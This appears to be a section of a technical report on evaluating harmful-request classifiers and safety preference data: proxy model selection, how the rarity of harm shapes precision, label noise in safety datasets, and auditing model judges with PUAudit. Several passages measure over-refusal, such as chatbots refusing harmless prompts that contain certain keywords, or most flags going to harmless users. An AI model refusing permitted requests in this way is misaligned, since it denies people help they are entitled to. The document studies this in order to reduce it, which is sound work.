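On one task built from CIFAR-10 photographs, choosing models by proxy accuracy instead of true labels lowered accuracy by less than three points for every algorithm except Holistic-PU, which dropped from 82% to 50%, no better than guessing. Proxy AUC was less reliable for choosing an accurate model. For P3MIX-E, selecting by it produced a model with a high ranking score of 0.93 but an accuracy of 50%, because the model ranked the photographs well but put them all on the same side of its threshold. Wang and colleagues conclude that the selection criterion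 should match the measure that matters in use.

Proxy accuracy would mislead the developer because it inherits the weakness of accuracy. With π at 1%, a classifier that flags nothing scores 1.00, while one with 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate scores 0.99. Giving missed harm the extra weight w used in training changes the criterion to

(1 + w) × π × recall − flag rate.

At w = 99, this criterion is recall minus the flag rate. The useful classifier scores 0.92, and classifiers that flag nothing or everything score zero. This difference also equals (1 − π) times the difference between recall and the false-positive rate, so choosing the classifier with the highest score minimizes balanced error even if π is unknown. The criterion is derived here from the weighted risk, and the benchmark did not test it. Like the other two criteria, it assumes that the labeled prompts are representative.

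### The effect of prevalence

A classifier's recall and false-positive rate do not change when harmful requests become rarer, as long as the requests of each class stay the same. Its precision changes a great deal. These are the results for 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate:

| Harmful share of requests | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 5% | 71% |
| 1% | 32% |
| 0.5% | 19% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

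If 0.5% of requests are harmful, a million requests include 5,000 harmful ones. The classifier catches 4,750 of them and wrongly flags 19,900 harmless ones. If a chatbot refused every flagged request, about four out of five refusals would go to people who had asked for nothing harmful.

The share of harmful prompts in safety benchmarks is close to that in the top row of the table. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) reports harmful shares of 53% for WildGuardMix, 52% for WildJailbreak, 55% for BeaverTails and 63% for a collection of multi-turn attacks. Using equal classes is a sensible way to measure recall and false positives with few prompts. But many papers report F1, which combines recall with precision and therefore depends on the harmful share. The classifier in the table would have an F1 of 0.96 on a test set where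 half the requests are harmful, and 0.32 where 0.5% are.

Benchmarks also contain many harmless prompts that are borderline, so the developer should measure the false-positive rate separately on borderline and ordinary harmless prompts, then average the two rates, weighting each by that type's share of the logs.

Small benchmarks can't confirm that a false-positive rate is low enough. For half the flags to be correct at 0.5% prevalence, the rate has to be below 0.48%. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, and a model that refused none of them could still have a rate of 1.2%. On 3,000 random harmless log entries, a rate of 0.48% would produce about 14 false flags, giving a confidence interval for the rate of roughly 0.3% to 0.8%.

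### How reliable preference labels are

The preference pairs need a separate audit, because the "preferred" and "rejected" labels in public datasets often don't correspond to safe and unsafe answers. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used GPT-4o-mini to classify each answer in two popular datasets as safe or unsafe. The model classified 82.2% of the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected answers in HH-RLHF as safe. Therefore, at most about 15% of the 92,840 pairs could contrast a safe preferred answer with an unsafe rejected one.

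Most of these labels probably aren't mistakes. A preferred answer in PKU-SafeRLHF only has to be the safer of the two. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) describes how HH-RLHF combines two tasks. In one, annotators chose the more helpful answer. In the other, they chose the more harmful answer after testers had tried to provoke harm without explicit guidelines on what counted as harm. The percentages also depend on one model's judgment under one policy.

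Other studies measured disagreement more directly. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on HH-RLHF's labels, and the model's predictions contradicted 25% of them. Reversing those labels raised the DPO model's win rate against the SFT model from 51.0% to 55.7%, which suggests that the reversals fixed more labels than they made wrong. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues selected 1,275 WildGuardMix prompts that were difficult for classifiers and had people relabel them. The new harm labels matched the originals for 72% of the prompts. Because these prompts were chosen for their difficulty, agreement should be higher across the whole dataset. The annotators also disagreed with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

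Part of the disagreement comes from annotators who contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the most inconsistent human annotators reversed the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts. It recommends asking some questions twice, reworded and with the answers reordered. These checks miss an annotator who consistently applies the wrong definition.

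*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) separates three causes of disagreement among annotators, which call for different responses but are hidden by a majority vote. An annotator who rates the whole conversation when asked to rate the answer needs better training. If a ban on "offensive language" doesn't mention quotations in a history lesson, the policy needs clearer wording. And if people hold different values, someone has to decide whose view the model should follow.

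Dataset builders often accept a fair number of errors. Ji and colleagues accepted batches with a pass rate of 80%, then had a human team recheck 10% of the data and required at least 85% of that sample to be good. If 15% of safe-unsafe labels were reversed, the developer would need about twice as many pairs to get the same precision.

Model judges make labels cheaper, and they can agree with people as closely as people agree with each other. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), model judges and humans agreed on whether a final answer was unsafe with a kappa of 0.74. But a verdict alone doesn't show whether the judge misread the request or applied the policy wrongly.

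Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, have a language model record simple facts, such as the topic, whether the prompt asks for a method and whether the answer refuses. Eight fixed rules turn these facts into a verdict. For example, a refusal is justified if the prompt asks for a method on a sensitive topic. A reviewer can then trace a bad label to a wrong fact or a bad rule. The system produced usable output for 192 of 200 test prompts, and all eight failures were harmful prompts about self-harm. Dropping failed cases would therefore lose examples from one of the categories where they matter most.

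The developer could have reviewers read 300 randomly chosen pairs from the 1,000 safe-unsafe pairs in the proposed training set, without seeing which answer is preferred. They should judge each answer separately under the current policy. If 10% of the sampled pairs are wrong, the rate for the full set is probably between 7% and 14%.

### Auditing a judge with PU learning

When people can check only some of a model judge's verdicts, the unchecked ones are a mixture of right and wrong. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, treat this as a PU problem. In their method, PUAudit, each item is a comparison between two answers, and it is positive if the recorded preference matches the human one. Comparisons with human-confirmed preferences are the labeled positives, and those judged only by a model are unlabeled.

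PUAudit represents each comparison by the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one in the internal space of a frozen reward model. It keeps about half of the confirmed comparisons, those that point in similar directions. It then uses partial optimal transport to match a fixed share m of the unlabeled comparisons to the confirmed ones at the lowest total distance. The share m plays the role of π, and PUAudit estimates it from how often the judge agrees with people on held-out data. If a comparison's matching score is less than half the highest score, PUAudit reverses the judge's verdict.

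The proof that this works assumes that correct preferences point in roughly the same direction and wrong ones do not. It also assumes SCAR, meaning that the confirmed comparisons come from the same distribution as all the correct ones. SCAR is doubtful here because, as the paper notes in its motivation, people tend to check fluent or important answers. The experiments split human-labeled data at random, so they did not test the method on selectively checked data.

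On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbot answers, PUAudit raised a small Mistral judge's agreement with humans in all six question categories, by 8 to 26 points. The largest gain was from 37.6% to 63.5%, only about one point above the 62.4% that reversing all the judge's original verdicts in that category would have given. A Qwen judge's agreement rose by 1.5 to 6.9 points in four categories and fell slightly in the other two. A third judge's agreement fell by 12 points in one category.

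On MT-Bench, another set of comparisons, average agreement across four judges rose from 69.4% to 73.9%. PUAudit reversed 9.8% of the verdicts. For agreement to rise that much, about 73% of the reversals must have been correct, which means PUAudit corrected slightly under a quarter of the wrong verdicts. The result depended heavily on the model that supplied the internal representations. With one alternative, PUAudit reversed every verdict and agreement dropped to 30.6%.

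None of these data concern safety, where a wrong reversal could train a model to prefer a harmful answer. A developer would do better to use the scores to decide which verdicts people review first. In the MT-Bench test, reviewers would have found errors in 73% of the verdicts PUAudit marked for reversal, compared with 31% of verdicts chosen at random.

### Signs of failure

Several faults produce similar symptoms. A model may miss harmful requests in Wolof because the training set has few Wolof refusals, or because the screen left compliant answers in the general data. The table lists checks that help distinguish such causes.

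| Sign | Likely causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses harm in one category or language | Few labels of that kind, or a filter or judge that fails on it | Measure recall by kind, then read unflagged log entries of that kind |
| The model refuses harmless prompts with certain keywords | Those words appear mainly in refusal examples | Compare refusals on matched prompts with and without the word |
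| Refusals of harmful prompts fall during DPO | Pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers, which cause likelihood displacement | Track the preferred answers' probability and count the safe-unsafe pairs |
| Estimates of π differ between methods | Overlapping classes or unrepresentative labels | Read a random sample of the logs |
| Recall is high on testers' prompts but low on harmful log entries | Testers and users write different requests | Compare the kinds of request in the two sets |
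| Benchmark F1 is high, but most flags in use are wrong | Harm is much rarer in traffic than in the benchmark | Recalculate precision with the estimated π |
| The classifier ranks prompts well but flags nearly everything | A bad threshold | Reset it using verified prompts of both classes |

Small changes in these numbers may be noise. In Lyu and Rahmani's experiment, the refusal rate on toxic prompts, averaged over five runs, fell from 86.1% to 85.0% after DPO on 465 pairs. On 600 test prompts, that difference would be about seven prompts, too few to justify changing the data.

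If the developer adds refusal examples to fix failures among the 600 prompts and then tests on the same 600, the score can also rise even if the model does no better on new requests. Keeping 200 of the prompts unused until the final version avoids this, but the smaller sample widens the margin of error to about three percentage points when recall is 95%.
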